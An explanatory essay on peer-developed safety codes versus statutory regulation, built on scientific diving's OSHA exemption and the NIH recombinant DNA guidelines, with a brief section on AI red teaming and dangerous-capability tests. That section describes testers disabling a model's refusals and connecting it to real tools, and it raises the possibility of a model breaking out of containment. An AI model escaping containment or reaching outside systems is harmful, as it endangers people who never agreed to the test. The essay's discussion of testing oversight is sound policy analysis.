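# Can peer-developed safety codes for hazardous testing replace statutory rules?

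## What a peer-developed safety code is and how law can use one

People who do dangerous work often write safety rules for themselves before any government does. Divers agree on how deep to go and for how long, and chemical companies agree on how to store materials that can explode. A peer-developed safety code is a set of rules that the people or organizations doing the hazardous work write themselves and adopt without being legally required to. Statutory rules are duties set by a legislature, or by an agency under a law, that the state can enforce.

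Whether a peer-developed code can replace statutory rules becomes a question when a government decides to regulate a field that already has a code. The practitioners tell officials that their code already keeps people safe, that the proposed rules suit a different kind of work, and that the law should exempt them. Scientific divers in the United States argued this and won an exemption from federal diving rules. The companies that build the most capable AI models have since written codes for their own hazardous tests, which raises the same question.

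Officials can combine peer-developed codes with statutory rules rather than choose one or the other. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a standard work on how governments and industries share regulation, starts from the premise that state and private rules always depend on each other to some extent, so the useful work is choosing the mix.

### Five ways for law to treat a code

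A legislature can simply ignore the code. Trade associations and professional societies have written tens of thousands of standards, and a great many of them have no legal force. Even so, an ignored code can find its way into court. Judges hearing malpractice suits have looked to the American Medical Association's code of ethics, for instance. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes the same point about AI: regulators and courts often use voluntary standards as reference points for what counts as reasonable conduct. (The organization advocates industry self-regulation, so it has a stake in the argument.)

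A second treatment is conditional exemption, which frees people from a legal rule if they meet stated conditions, such as following a code. Under the American mine safety act of 1977, for example, a mine operator can ask to replace a federal safety standard at that mine with another method that always protects the miners at least as well. Ayres and Braithwaite report that the mine safety agency granted about 600 such petitions in the first five years and fined a few companies for breaking the terms they had proposed.

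Incorporation by reference makes a privately written standard legally binding. Many American states have done this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association publishes. Aviation authorities do something similar for individual airlines. An airline writes the procedures for a new route, including the flight path and the survival equipment on board, and once the authority approves them, breaching them is an offense. Violating an approved plan can lead to prison. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received a 60-day prison sentence for ignoring a roof support plan that the Labor Department had approved. The sentence followed a roof fall that killed one miner and injured another.

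Under a presumption of conformity, whoever follows a recognized standard counts as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. European product law relies heavily on this presumption. A toy maker who follows the recognized European toy standard does not have to prove separately that the toy meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers. A maker may use another design but must then prove that it meets those requirements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a related but weaker legal effect.

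Finally, a government agency can supervise the industry body that writes the code and enforces it as binding rules on its members. Such a supervised body is called a self-regulatory organization. The American example is the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became FINRA, the model for one current proposal for AI. In 1968 the association inspected 45 percent of its members. The following year, government inspectors visited 5.5 percent of the dealers who were not members. These figures, which Ayres and Braithwaite take from an earlier study, measure how many dealers were inspected, not how much fraud was prevented.

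These treatments fall between replacing statutory rules and shaping them. A code replaces a statute to the extent that practitioners decide both what the duty is and what happens to people who neglect it. It shapes a statute when legislators borrow its content but keep the power to bind and punish. Conditional exemption comes closest to replacement, although the statutory rule still applies to anyone who stops meeting the conditions. Incorporation is close to shaping, because practitioners supplied the text but can no longer release anyone from it. A presumption leaves the duty in the statute and makes following the code the easiest way to meet it. A supervised body continues to write and enforce rules, but a public agency can overrule them. If the law ignores a code, practitioners have to satisfy both the code and any statute that covers the same work. Where no such statute exists, the code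 has replaced one by default, without anyone deciding that it should.

A government that grants exemptions can also choose how strict the fallback rule is. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest making it strict where the people at risk have little power, so that firms that want something different have to justify it.

### The case for codes

The main argument for peer-developed codes is that people inside an industry know more about what happens there than government inspectors do. In his fieldwork in the drug industry, Braithwaite found that the government inspector at one Australian plant came alone, for one day a year, with notice. The parent company's own inspectors came unannounced twice a year, usually three of them, and stayed for more than a week. One quality manager periodically slipped understrength samples into his laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them, which a government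 inspector had no legal authority to do. Public inspection is limited even where the stakes are very high. At the end of the 1980s, American regulators monitored only 1 or 2 percent of the safety-related activities at nuclear plants in a year.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when this advantage matters most. A regulator can prescribe what firms do, which works if the firms are much alike and their technology is stable. It can instead prescribe results, if officials can measure them at reasonable cost. Where neither condition holds, it may be better to require each firm to study its own hazards, write its own controls and, in stronger versions, follow them. Meat processing in the United States has worked partly this way since 1996. Inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. Each plant must now identify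 the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it and keep records that officials may examine. Unlike a voluntary code, this is a legal duty, but both rest on the same claim about who knows the hazard.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that models differ so widely in design and use, and change so quickly, that a regulator cannot know in advance which fixed limits to write. They therefore favor flexible management duties, but would not leave the matter to the companies, because such duties work only if someone oversees the companies.

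The next argument is speed. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of research identifying a new industrial carcinogen. Officials drafting one rule for every industry may spend years answering objections, while a company can tighten its own rule at once. This example concerns rules for a single firm. A code for a whole profession needs agreement among its members, so some of the delay is likely to return.

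Practitioners also care what their peers think of them. A worker on one of the construction sites that the researcher Joseph Rees studied said he lost his temper when the safety engineer corrected him, even when the engineer was right, because "he's just not one of us." Workers listened to labor representatives who had done the same work, even when they were much blunter. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* describes a similar effect among companies, in which an industry's leaders raise the standard and then pull the laggards up toward it. This is plausible where the laggards want the leaders' good opinion, but it helps little with a firm that doesn't.

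### The case against

The basic objection to self-written rules is conflict of interest, and their best-known advocates concede it. Ayres and Braithwaite write that companies may be more capable than government of regulating their own work but are not necessarily more willing. They expect a voluntary program to stop violations that cost the company money, those that cost it nothing, and some that pay only in the short term, but they say managers will commonly ignore recommendations that go further. Coglianese and Lazer likewise assume in their model that firms know more than the regulator about how to reduce the harm but lack the motive to pay for it or to reveal what they know.

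Braithwaite often saw internal safety staff win arguments against production managers. But a drug company that ships a bad batch faces lawsuits and angry customers, so its interests overlap a good deal with the public's. The overlap is smaller where the harm would fall on strangers. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash consider that kind of harm and conclude that strategies aimed at firms' internal management can do some good but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

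Peer-developed codes also lack strong penalties. A professional society can criticize or expel a member, but it cannot close a site or send anyone to prison. Even inside a company, private authority may not be enough. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that managers have trouble getting workers to wear safety helmets until they can say that the government requires it.

A voluntary code also cannot bind those who refuse to join. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how to protect advanced models from theft and misuse, argue that strict requirements in an industry certification scheme discourage firms from joining, so the organizers are likely to soften them. They compare four approaches and rate self-regulation lowest for security and compliance, and government-enforced standards highest for both but also most burdensome.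 These ratings are judgments based on seven American security regimes and on interviews, and nobody has tried the four approaches side by side. Priest (1997–98), in *The Privatization of Regulation*, lists conditions that make self-regulation more likely to work, including a small number of firms, high costs of leaving the industry and a history of cooperation. Fields that lack these conditions will have more trouble with holdouts.

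Outsiders who had no say in the code may also be hurt. Having a say makes a practical difference. American mine safety officials told Braithwaite that protests by local miners had in some cases forced the agency to withdraw its approval of a company's roof plan. People who live near a plant, or whose computers share a network with a test, may not even know that a code exists. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups a formal place in rulemaking and enforcement. A published reply, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, objects that they underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups can influence such arrangements.

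Letting outsiders read the records may also discourage frank reporting. When the US Food and Drug Administration required drug-testing laboratories to set up internal quality units, the industry argued that their staff would stop reporting frankly if officials and consumer groups could see what they wrote. The agency accepted this argument. It still audits whether the units have effective systems, but it does not routinely ask for their findings, so people outside the firm usually cannot use them as evidence.

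Ayres and Braithwaite answer most of these objections with a hybrid they call enforced self-regulation. Each firm writes its own rules, an agency approves them or sends them back, and the state punishes violations. The firm's head of compliance must tell the agency whenever management overrules the safety staff, and failing to do so is a crime. When they wrote, they could point to industries that used parts of the scheme, but none that used all of it.

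### Testing AI by attacking it

Red teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it do harm, to find its weaknesses. With an AI model, testers may try to talk it into explaining how to make a weapon, or hide instructions in a web page that it will read. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Testers might build a practice network with known flaws, give the model an intruder's tools, and record how far it gets. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run these tests, as do independent evaluators, which are outside organizations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practice.

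To learn what a model could do if someone misused it, testers may switch off the safeguards that normally make it refuse, connect it to working tools and instruct it to succeed. The only difference between such a test and a real attack is then containment, meaning the measures that keep a hazardous test from affecting anything outside it. If someone leaves an internet connection open by mistake, the model could reach computers belonging to people who never agreed to take part. Testing AI on public roads has already killed a bystander. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car hit a woman who was crossing the street. Coglianese and Crum recount that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was, and the person who was supposed to take over was distracted.

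### Five questions to ask of any code

Whether a particular code could replace a statute depends on five things. They overlap with the features Mitch and colleagues found in effective security regimes (capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement), but the first concerns the people at risk.

1. Who can be hurt? A code is easier to defend when the danger falls on practitioners who understand it and have accepted it than when it falls on bystanders.
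2. How do practitioners measure the safety record? A safety record is the count of harmful events set against the amount of work done, such as injuries per 10,000 dives. A low count alone may only mean that little work took place, or that few people reported what went wrong.
3. Who checks compliance? It may be the practitioners themselves, their peers, an auditor whom they pay or a public inspector, and each has different reasons to look closely.
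4. What happens to those who refuse the code? They may lose standing among colleagues, lose access to money or facilities, fall under the statutory rule, or carry on as before.
5. Which public authority stands behind the code? A backstop regulator is a public authority that can inspect, penalize or stop the work when the code fails. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the heavier the sanctions such an authority holds in reserve, the less often it will need to use them.

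## Scientific diving: a code that earned an exemption from federal rules

Scientific divers observe animals, collect specimens and run experiments underwater. Apart from drowning, the main danger is pressure. A diver breathing compressed air absorbs extra nitrogen, which can form bubbles in the blood and tissues if the diver comes up too quickly. This is called decompression illness, a term that also covers air escaping from damaged lungs into the bloodstream. It ranges from itching and joint pain to paralysis and, rarely, death. A badly planned scientific dive is most likely to hurt the diver or the diver's partner, and both know the risks.

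### From a university manual to a federal rule

The Scripps Institution of Oceanography, part of the University of California, wrote the first shared safety rules for scientific diving in the early 1950s. Other institutions copied them and adjusted them to local waters. In 1973 the diving boards of ten major institutions accepted the university's diving guide as the minimum for their own programs. This history comes from the preamble to *Educational/Scientific Diving*, the 1982 rule in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, exempted them.

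Federal regulation of diving began with concern about commercial divers. In 1975 the United Brotherhood of Carpenters and Joiners, a union with many members in commercial diving, asked the government for an emergency safety standard covering all professional dives. According to *A History of Exemption*, by the American Academy of Underwater Sciences (AAUS), OSHA issued the emergency standard in 1976, withdrew it after diving contractors challenged it in court, and wrote a permanent one. AAUS is the association of scientific diving programs, organized in 1977.

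The permanent standard, published in July 1977, did not exempt scientific diving. The Coast Guard, which had taken part in the same hearings and was writing its own similar standard, did exempt research diving by educational institutions.

Scientific divers asked OSHA to reconsider. When the agency called for information in 1979, every educational institution that replied wanted an exemption. In March 1982 OSHA proposed one for educational institutions and asked whether it should also cover scientists who dive for government agencies and private firms. It received 164 written comments and held hearings in Washington and Los Angeles. More than 135 commenters supported an exemption for all scientific diving, and the final rule of November 26, 1982, granted it.

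OSHA gave two reasons for the exemption. First, scientific divers do different work from commercial divers. Commercial divers build, weld, cut, move heavy objects and use explosives, where and when the project requires. Scientific divers mostly observe and collect, with tools no heavier than pliers, and can choose their site and conditions. Second, OSHA considered scientific divers' existing self-regulation effective, based on their accident record. The deputy director of Scripps attributed the system's success to the fact that working divers wrote and enforced the rules, so anyone who broke them had to answer to colleagues rather than to an outside agency.

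One of these reasons weakens the other. If scientific diving is lighter work in better conditions, it should produce fewer injuries even under a mediocre code, so a low injury count is weaker evidence that the code is good. OSHA did not try to separate the two explanations for the low count.

The Carpenters Union opposed the exemption. It said some of its members moved between kinds of diving, so there was no clear line between scientific and commercial diving, and it feared employers would call commercial dives scientific to escape the standard. A representative of the union's pile drivers praised the scientists' safety record but said it was not reason enough to exempt them.

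The union wanted each employer to apply instead for a variance, which is permission to depart from a safety standard. To get one, an employer must show that its own method protects workers equally well. OSHA grants variances to individual diving employers, as in *Jardon and Howard Technologies, Incorporated; Grant of a Permanent Variance*. The scientists replied that they would spend money and time getting permission for what they had done safely for thirty years. The chairman of one university's diving board said that a three-month delay would in effect end his research funding. OSHA accepted this argument, noting that a variance could take 120 days and sometimes a year or more.

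The choice between a variance and an exemption mattered because an employer seeking a variance has to prove its case to OSHA before departing from the standard, while an employer relying on the exemption decides for itself that it qualifies, and no one has to check until an inspector arrives. But a diver at the University of California, Santa Cruz, pointed out that most of the pressure for an exemption came from employees, who had written the code for their own protection. That is a good answer to the suspicion that employers were trying to save money at their workers' expense.

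### The conditions

The exemption is itself a federal regulation, and it applies only to programs that meet its conditions. A program must have a diving safety manual that covers all its diving operations, emergency care (including how to get an injured diver to a pressure chamber), and the training and certification of divers. It must also have a diving control board made up mostly of active divers. The board must have the power to approve and monitor projects, revise the manual, make sure people follow it, certify how deep each diver may go, and discipline anyone who dives unsafely.

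OSHA wrote only one diving practice into the conditions, the buddy system, under which each scuba diver stays in continuous contact with another diver in the water. It left depth limits, training hours and equipment to the programs. This resembles the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Lazer describe, because the government specifies who must control the hazard and with what powers, and the people doing the work write the detailed rules. The board at Moss Landing Laboratories in California, for example, consisted of the diving officer, a chairman, a health and safety officer and four divers elected by the laboratory.

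The union challenged the exemption in a federal appeals court. In April 1984 the court ordered the government to hear evidence about the union's members and to explain how it would classify doubtful cases. OSHA answered with four guidelines, which stand in the regulations as OSHA's *Guidelines for Scientific Diving* (1985):

1. Active scientific divers must form a majority of the control board, and the board must have "autonomous and absolute authority" over the program's diving.
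2. The project must aim to advance science, so its data cannot be proprietary.
3. The diver's tasks must be those of an observer and data gatherer. Construction and troubleshooting do not count.
4. The divers must be scientists or scientists in training, because the work calls for scientific expertise.

The union objected that a board deciding about safety did not need a majority of scientists, and that the guidelines gave divers no right to refuse a dive. OSHA replied in *Educational/Scientific Diving* (1985) that the science in a project affects how people carry out the dive, so the two cannot be judged separately. It also said that scientific programs already let divers refuse and had no reason to stop. The second reply is weak, because OSHA had imposed its other conditions to make sure that good habits would continue, and relied on custom only for the right to refuse.

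The rule about data also has little to do with safety. In 1982 OSHA had declined to distinguish between profit-making and nonprofit diving, but under the guidelines a firm whose client keeps the results secret loses the exemption, even if its divers are as careful as any university's. OSHA argued that people diving to advance science had produced the good safety record, so the exemption should cover only them.

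A program that meets every condition is exempt only from the commercial diving standard. Its employer must still record and report injuries and illnesses under the general federal rules. If the program fails any condition, or the employer chooses not to have a control board, the commercial standard applies. This gives reluctant employers a reason to follow the code that they would not have if it were purely voluntary.

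AAUS publishes the most widely used version of the code. Its standards let a diver certified at one member institution work with divers from another, so leaving the system makes joint research harder for a program. AAUS also notes that courts in civil lawsuits ask whether a program met its community's standards of practice. The federal conditions do not require membership, however. *Pressure-Related Injury Incidence in Scientific Diving 2008* (Haigler, McNamee and Whippo, 2025), an AAUS report, states that a 2022 OSHA memo recognized the association as the body that sets best practice for scientific diving.

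### Where the exemption ends: the Houston Aquarium

The Houston Aquarium runs an entertainment complex in Texas with large tanks, a restaurant and rides. Its divers feed the animals and clean the tanks. At the end of 2011 an employee complained to OSHA that the divers "weren't doing anything scientific whatsoever," according to a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations.

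The OSHA officer who inspected the aquarium at first recommended no citation because he thought the exemption applied. The employee took the complaint to OSHA's national office, which sent the officer back. In July 2012, OSHA cited the company for serious violations of the commercial standard. Among other things, its divers had no two-way communication system or reserve air supply.

Both sides agreed that the aquarium had a safety manual and a control board, but they disagreed about whether its diving was scientific. The judge classified the dives by purpose and ruled that removing dead animals for laboratory examination was scientific. Feeding and cleaning did not qualify, nor did "event dives," in which divers might dress in costumes and hold up signs for customers. The company accepted the ruling on event dives but appealed the one on feeding and cleaning.

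In February 2019 the commission ruled two to one against the aquarium. The majority in OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Houston Aquarium, Inc* relied on the definition in the 1982 rule, which covers only divers "whose sole purpose for diving is to perform scientific research tasks." It took research to mean systematic inquiry and found no study, no compiled observations and no papers. The dive logs contained little more than the time underwater and a word or two such as "scrub." The majority added that even if the aquarium did research elsewhere, cleaning a tank would only support that research and would not itself be a research task.

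A federal appeals court reversed the decision in July 2020. Writing for three judges in *Houston Aquarium, Incorporated v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, Higginson (2020) said that the commission had focused on the single word "research" and should have read the definition as a whole. The divers were trained scientists who watched the animals for signs of injury or odd behavior, and keeping marine life alive in an artificial environment was a scientific task. Feeding fish was also nothing like the construction work the commercial standard was meant to cover.

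Part of the opinion concerned safety. In tanks 12 or 14 feet deep, a diver who lost air could surface as fast as he could switch to a second supply. An expert had testified that extra equipment might endanger the divers and the animals. Higginson also noted that the aquarium had had no diving injuries since opening.

The commission's reading is closer to the wording of the rule, since few people would call scrubbing algae off a window a research task. But the commercial standard would have done little to protect a diver in a shallow, clear tank, so the court's reading better matches the hazard. The two conflict because OSHA based the exemption on the purpose of the dive rather than its danger. The commercial standard therefore still covers a costumed diver who entertains diners in the same tank at the same depth.

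OSHA had rarely, if ever, inspected this or any other aquarium for compliance with the commercial standard. It acted here because an employee complained, and complained again when the first inspection produced no result. The public authority behind the code has real powers, but in practice it may depend on divers to report their employers.

### The British alternative

Britain has a code for scientific divers but does not exempt them from the law. The Diving at Work Regulations 1997 apply to anyone who dives for work, including scientists. They require a written plan for each diving project, a supervisor appointed in writing, approved qualifications for the divers and a current certificate of medical fitness. To supplement these general duties, the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, approves a separate code of practice for each main kind of diving, including one for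 scientific and archaeological projects.

Breaking the code is not in itself an offense. But if the regulator prosecutes someone for breaching the regulations and shows that they ignored the relevant part of the code, the court will find a breach unless the defendant proves they complied in some other way. Those who follow the code can expect the regulator to treat them as complying on the points it covers, much as under a presumption of conformity.

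A British scientific diver therefore has less freedom than an American one. The British regulator consults practitioners but decides which text to approve, whereas an American control board can revise its own manual without asking OSHA. But whether feeding fish counts as research matters less in Britain, because a dive outside the scientific code is still covered by the same regulations, and another code explains how to meet them.

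### The safety record

OSHA based its finding that self-regulation worked on a survey of 88 institutions with 5,441 divers, covering roughly 1965 to 1981. The survey and reports from other sources identified 39 incidents, including six deaths. The union calculated the death rate and called it high compared with other industries. OSHA answered that the union had used an outdated, much smaller estimate of the number of divers, but conceded that even the corrected rate "could still be a cause for concern." Six deaths among 5,441 divers over 15 years come to about 7 per 100,000 divers a year.

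The agency then turned to a different measure, which counted deaths, injuries and illnesses together. This was the standard method for comparing industries, but it gave a death the same weight as a minor ear injury. The formula divides the number of incidents by the hours worked and multiplies by 200,000, the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. OSHA assumed that each diver worked 2,000 hours. To be cautious, it also pretended that all 39 incidents had happened in a single year:

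39 ÷ (5,441 × 2,000) × 200,000 = 0.7 per 100 full-time workers

The industries that OSHA chose for comparison had rates between 1.7 and 16.2, so diving looked very safe. But scientific divers spend most of their working hours on land, and the formula treats them as if they were underwater all day. Haigler and colleagues acknowledge this. In their data, AAUS members reported 83 incidents in about 998,000 hours of diving between 2008 and 2017. The average diver spent around 19 hours a year underwater, roughly a hundredth of what the formula assumes. Counting only the hours underwater, the rate is about 17 incidents per 100 full-time workers, slightly above the highest of OSHA's comparison industries. That comparison is harsh on the divers, because a factory worker's hours include quiet ones, but OSHA's favorable result still depended heavily on the unrealistic assumption that divers work underwater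 full time.

Counting incidents per dive avoids this problem. *Decompression Illness* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2012) and *Dysbarism* (Savioli, Alfano and colleagues, 2022) both give rates of decompression illness of 0.015 percent of dives for scientific divers and 0.095 percent for commercial divers, about six times as high. Both papers took these figures from earlier literature, and neither reports the number of dives or their depth. *The USA scientific diving medical and safety experience* (Lang, 2005) cites rates for scientific divers ten times lower than those for both commercial and recreational divers, but *Dysbarism* puts the rate for recreational divers at 0.01 to 0.019 percent, about the same as for scientific divers.

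AAUS's own records are a firmer basis. Its members must report their dives and incidents every year. *The incidence of decompression illness in 10 years of scientific diving* (Dardeau, Pollock and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the reports for 1998 to 2007. Four people experienced in scientific diving separately classified each possible case of decompression illness, then agreed on a verdict. The review found 95 genuine incidents in 1,019,159 dives, including 33 cases of decompression illness. The rate of decompression illness was 0.32 cases per 10,000 dives, or about 0.003 percent, a fifth of the figure that the medical papers repeat. Two divers died of medical emergencies, one from a heart attack and the other suddenly and without explanation after a very short, shallow dive.

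Dardeau and colleagues list published rates of roughly 1 to 4 per 10,000 dives for recreational divers and, in a recent study, 1.4 to 10.3 for commercial divers, depending on depth. Scientific diving by AAUS members is clearly among the safer kinds, but it is much harder to say how much of this safety comes from the code.

Depth alone could explain a large part of the gap. Of the dives by AAUS members, 59 percent stayed above 10 meters and 2 percent went below 30. The shallow dives produced two of the 33 cases, partly because the reviewers' criteria ruled out most decompression illness on single dives of less than 9 meters. Without the shallow dives, the rate more than doubles, to about 0.7 per 10,000. Exposure matters strongly even within one organization. Savioli and colleagues give a rate of 0.03 percent for US Navy dives in general, but 1.3 percent for Navy dives in the 1970s to the maximum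 limits of depth and time.

Scientific divers also undergo medical checks, choose their conditions, and can usually come back another day. Dardeau and colleagues list training, oversight, and this low pressure to finish a dive as possible causes of the good record. The code requires some of these things, while others result from the nature of the work. Scientific divers in Antarctica, who also work within organized national programs, had a rate of 2.8 per 10,000, nearly nine times that of AAUS members.

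Light work does not guarantee safety either. OSHA exempted scuba instructors from the commercial standard in 1977 because their work was easier than that of commercial divers, yet one study estimated the combined rate for instructors and dive guides at 12.7 to 15.2 per 10,000.

To measure the code's own effect, researchers would have to compare programs that follow it with programs that do not, on dives of similar depth and length. Nobody appears to have done this, and AAUS's figures cannot be used for it because they cover only its members. Dardeau and colleagues cite an earlier review that found similar rates of pressure injury in 1998–2005 and in the late 1970s. That suggests the exemption did no great harm, but the Scripps rules were in use throughout, so comparing the two periods cannot show what would have happened without them.

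There is better evidence that following some set of rules matters. Xu and colleagues treated 5,278 cases of decompression illness among seafood divers in northern China, most of whom ignored the limits on time and depth and used poorly maintained equipment. A survey there in 2010 found about 13 cases per 10,000 dives. Annual cases at the treatment center fell from 535 in 2006 to 169 in 2010, after the local government tightened its management of the fishery and taught diving safety. Xu and colleagues credit the government's efforts, but their evidence is also a before-and-after comparison without a control group.

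The newest AAUS figures are lower still. Haigler and colleagues count 21 cases of decompression illness in 1,433,523 dives between 2008 and 2017, or about 0.15 per 10,000. They report a fall of roughly two-thirds from the previous decade, when they put the rate at 0.45. That figure matches the rate that AAUS's *DCI Incidence Rates* gives for all divers treated in a pressure chamber, before reviewers removed the misdiagnosed cases. From the reviewed rate of 0.32, the fall is about 55 percent. The Haigler report comes from the association whose exemption it defends, and it does not give the number of deaths.

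Under-reporting could affect the figures for both decades. Diving officers have some latitude in what they report, and Dardeau and colleagues say that some institutions may report only incidents that caused injury or lost working time, while others may report every event. Divers may also keep mild symptoms to themselves.

### What a record without accidents can prove

Many of the programs that wrote to OSHA in 1982 reported no accidents at all. How much this proves depends on the number of dives. Suppose that each dive carries the same small chance *p* of an accident, and that one dive does not affect another. The chance of getting through *n* dives without an accident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5 percent:

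(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* dives without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. The same holds for injuries and other rare events, such as an AI breaking out of containment during a test, as long as someone has counted the dives or tests.

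The rule gives very different results when applied to the records that programs sent to OSHA. The University of California had one injury, which makes the corresponding limit about 4.7/*n*.

| Program | Dives | Reported harm | Highest rate still plausible, per 10,000 dives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas and Electric | about 3,500 | no accidents | 8.6 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | about 6,300 (300 a year for 21 years) | no injuries | 4.8 |
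| University of California | more than 80,000 | one pressure injury | 0.6 |
| Marineland | more than 82,000 | no deaths or pressure injuries | 0.4 |

Even with its clean record, Pacific Gas and Electric could have had a risk almost as high as the 9.5 per 10,000 that the medical papers give for decompression illness among commercial divers. The two largest records rule out a risk of that size, if the reporting was complete. But programs with bad records had less reason to write to OSHA, so the records as a whole may make scientific diving look safer than it was. The Houston Aquarium's record is even harder to judge because the court's opinion does not give the number of dives needed to calculate the limit.

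Deaths are so rare that even a large record leaves the true risk uncertain. Marineland's 82,000 dives without a death are compatible with a true rate of one death in about 27,000 dives. At that rate, someone who made 100 dives a year for thirty years would have roughly a one in ten chance of dying underwater. A program would need three million dives without a death to show that the risk is below one in a million. All AAUS members together would take about 21 years to make that many dives at their average pace between 2008 and 2017.

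## Recombinant DNA: research guidelines in place of a statute

A badly planned scientific dive endangers the divers, but a laboratory accident with a new microbe could also harm people outside the laboratory. Biologists themselves raised this possibility in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species, called recombinant DNA, and make it multiply inside a living cell. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so a harmful gene put into it might spread from a laboratory worker to other people.

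### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter in *Science*. The committee asked researchers around the world to voluntarily put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. It also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider forming a committee to write guidelines. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), which recounts this history, noted that the technique was still not known to have created a hazardous organism.

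In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe the meeting that followed, held over four days in February 1975 on the California coast. About 150 people came, including 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. They concluded that most experiments could go ahead behind suitable barriers, but that a few were too dangerous to attempt yet.

An NIH committee then turned these conclusions into detailed rules. In July 1976, all but one of its 14 members worked in biology or medicine. Most critics who wrote in about its 1975 draft thought the rules were too lax. NIH released the final Guidelines on June 23, 1976, and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976).

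The 1974 pause and the Asilomar recommendations were peer-developed codes in the full sense, since nobody had to follow them. The Guidelines were a hybrid, because scientists wrote most of the text but a government agency issued it and made compliance a condition of its grants.

### Matching the barriers to the hazard

Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute and one of the organizers of Asilomar, summarized the rules in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). The Guidelines first listed experiments that nobody should do for the time being, including using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms, making bacteria produce very powerful toxins, and deliberately releasing any engineered organism into the environment.

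For everything else, the Guidelines required two kinds of containment, so that each could make up for a failure in the other. Physical containment kept the organisms inside the laboratory and had four levels. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice. P2 and P3 added safeguards such as safety cabinets and air pressure lower than in the rest of the building. P4 required an isolated facility built for the purpose.

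Biological containment meant using organisms that would not survive if they escaped. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which does not normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the DNA carrier so that an inserted gene would survive outside special laboratory conditions no more than once in 100 million times. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people.

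The required combination depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. The more closely the source was related to humans, the more likely its genes, or viruses hidden among them, were to affect people. These were the rules for inserting unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |
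| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

By January 1977 NIH had not certified any EK3 system, so work with primate DNA was possible only in the few existing P4 facilities. Researchers could lower either physical or biological containment by one level if they purified the fragment to 99 percent and showed that it carried no harmful genes. Estimates of the risks were guesses, so the Guidelines set containment high at first, to be lowered as evidence came in.

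### Enforcement through funding

A scientist applying for an NIH grant had to estimate the hazard, name the containment level and certify that the laboratory had the necessary facilities. The scientist's institution had to set up a biohazard committee to inspect the equipment. These committees resembled the control boards in scientific diving, but NIH grant reviewers also checked the scientist's hazard estimate.

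The penalty for ignoring the Guidelines was loss of federal money. This was a heavier sanction than a professional society's disapproval, because few university laboratories could continue without grants. Other federal agencies soon applied the Guidelines to the research they funded. But NIH could not impose a comparable penalty on a company that funded its own research.

In 1981 the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, proposed removing even this penalty and turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that NIH's committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. NIH had added six members from outside biology to the committee in 1978.

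The rules became much looser. NIH lowered the containment levels in 1978 and twice in 1980, and in 1981 it exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80 percent of studies. This supports the argument that codes can change quickly, but most of these changes removed restrictions, which the researchers also wanted.

### Why Congress did not legislate

In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate recombinant DNA directly. The proposals ranged from a complete moratorium to licenses for laboratories and researchers, and would have covered privately funded work. Johnson records that two major bills, one in the Senate and one introduced in the House in 1978, cleared committee but never received a floor vote. A narrower 1980 bill, which would have required companies to tell the government what they were doing, also failed.

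The main bills failed largely because the danger came to look smaller while Congress considered them. In June 1977 infectious-disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the K-12 strain was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Biologists who opposed the bills used this conclusion in a lobbying campaign, and in September Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew support for the Senate bill he had sponsored.

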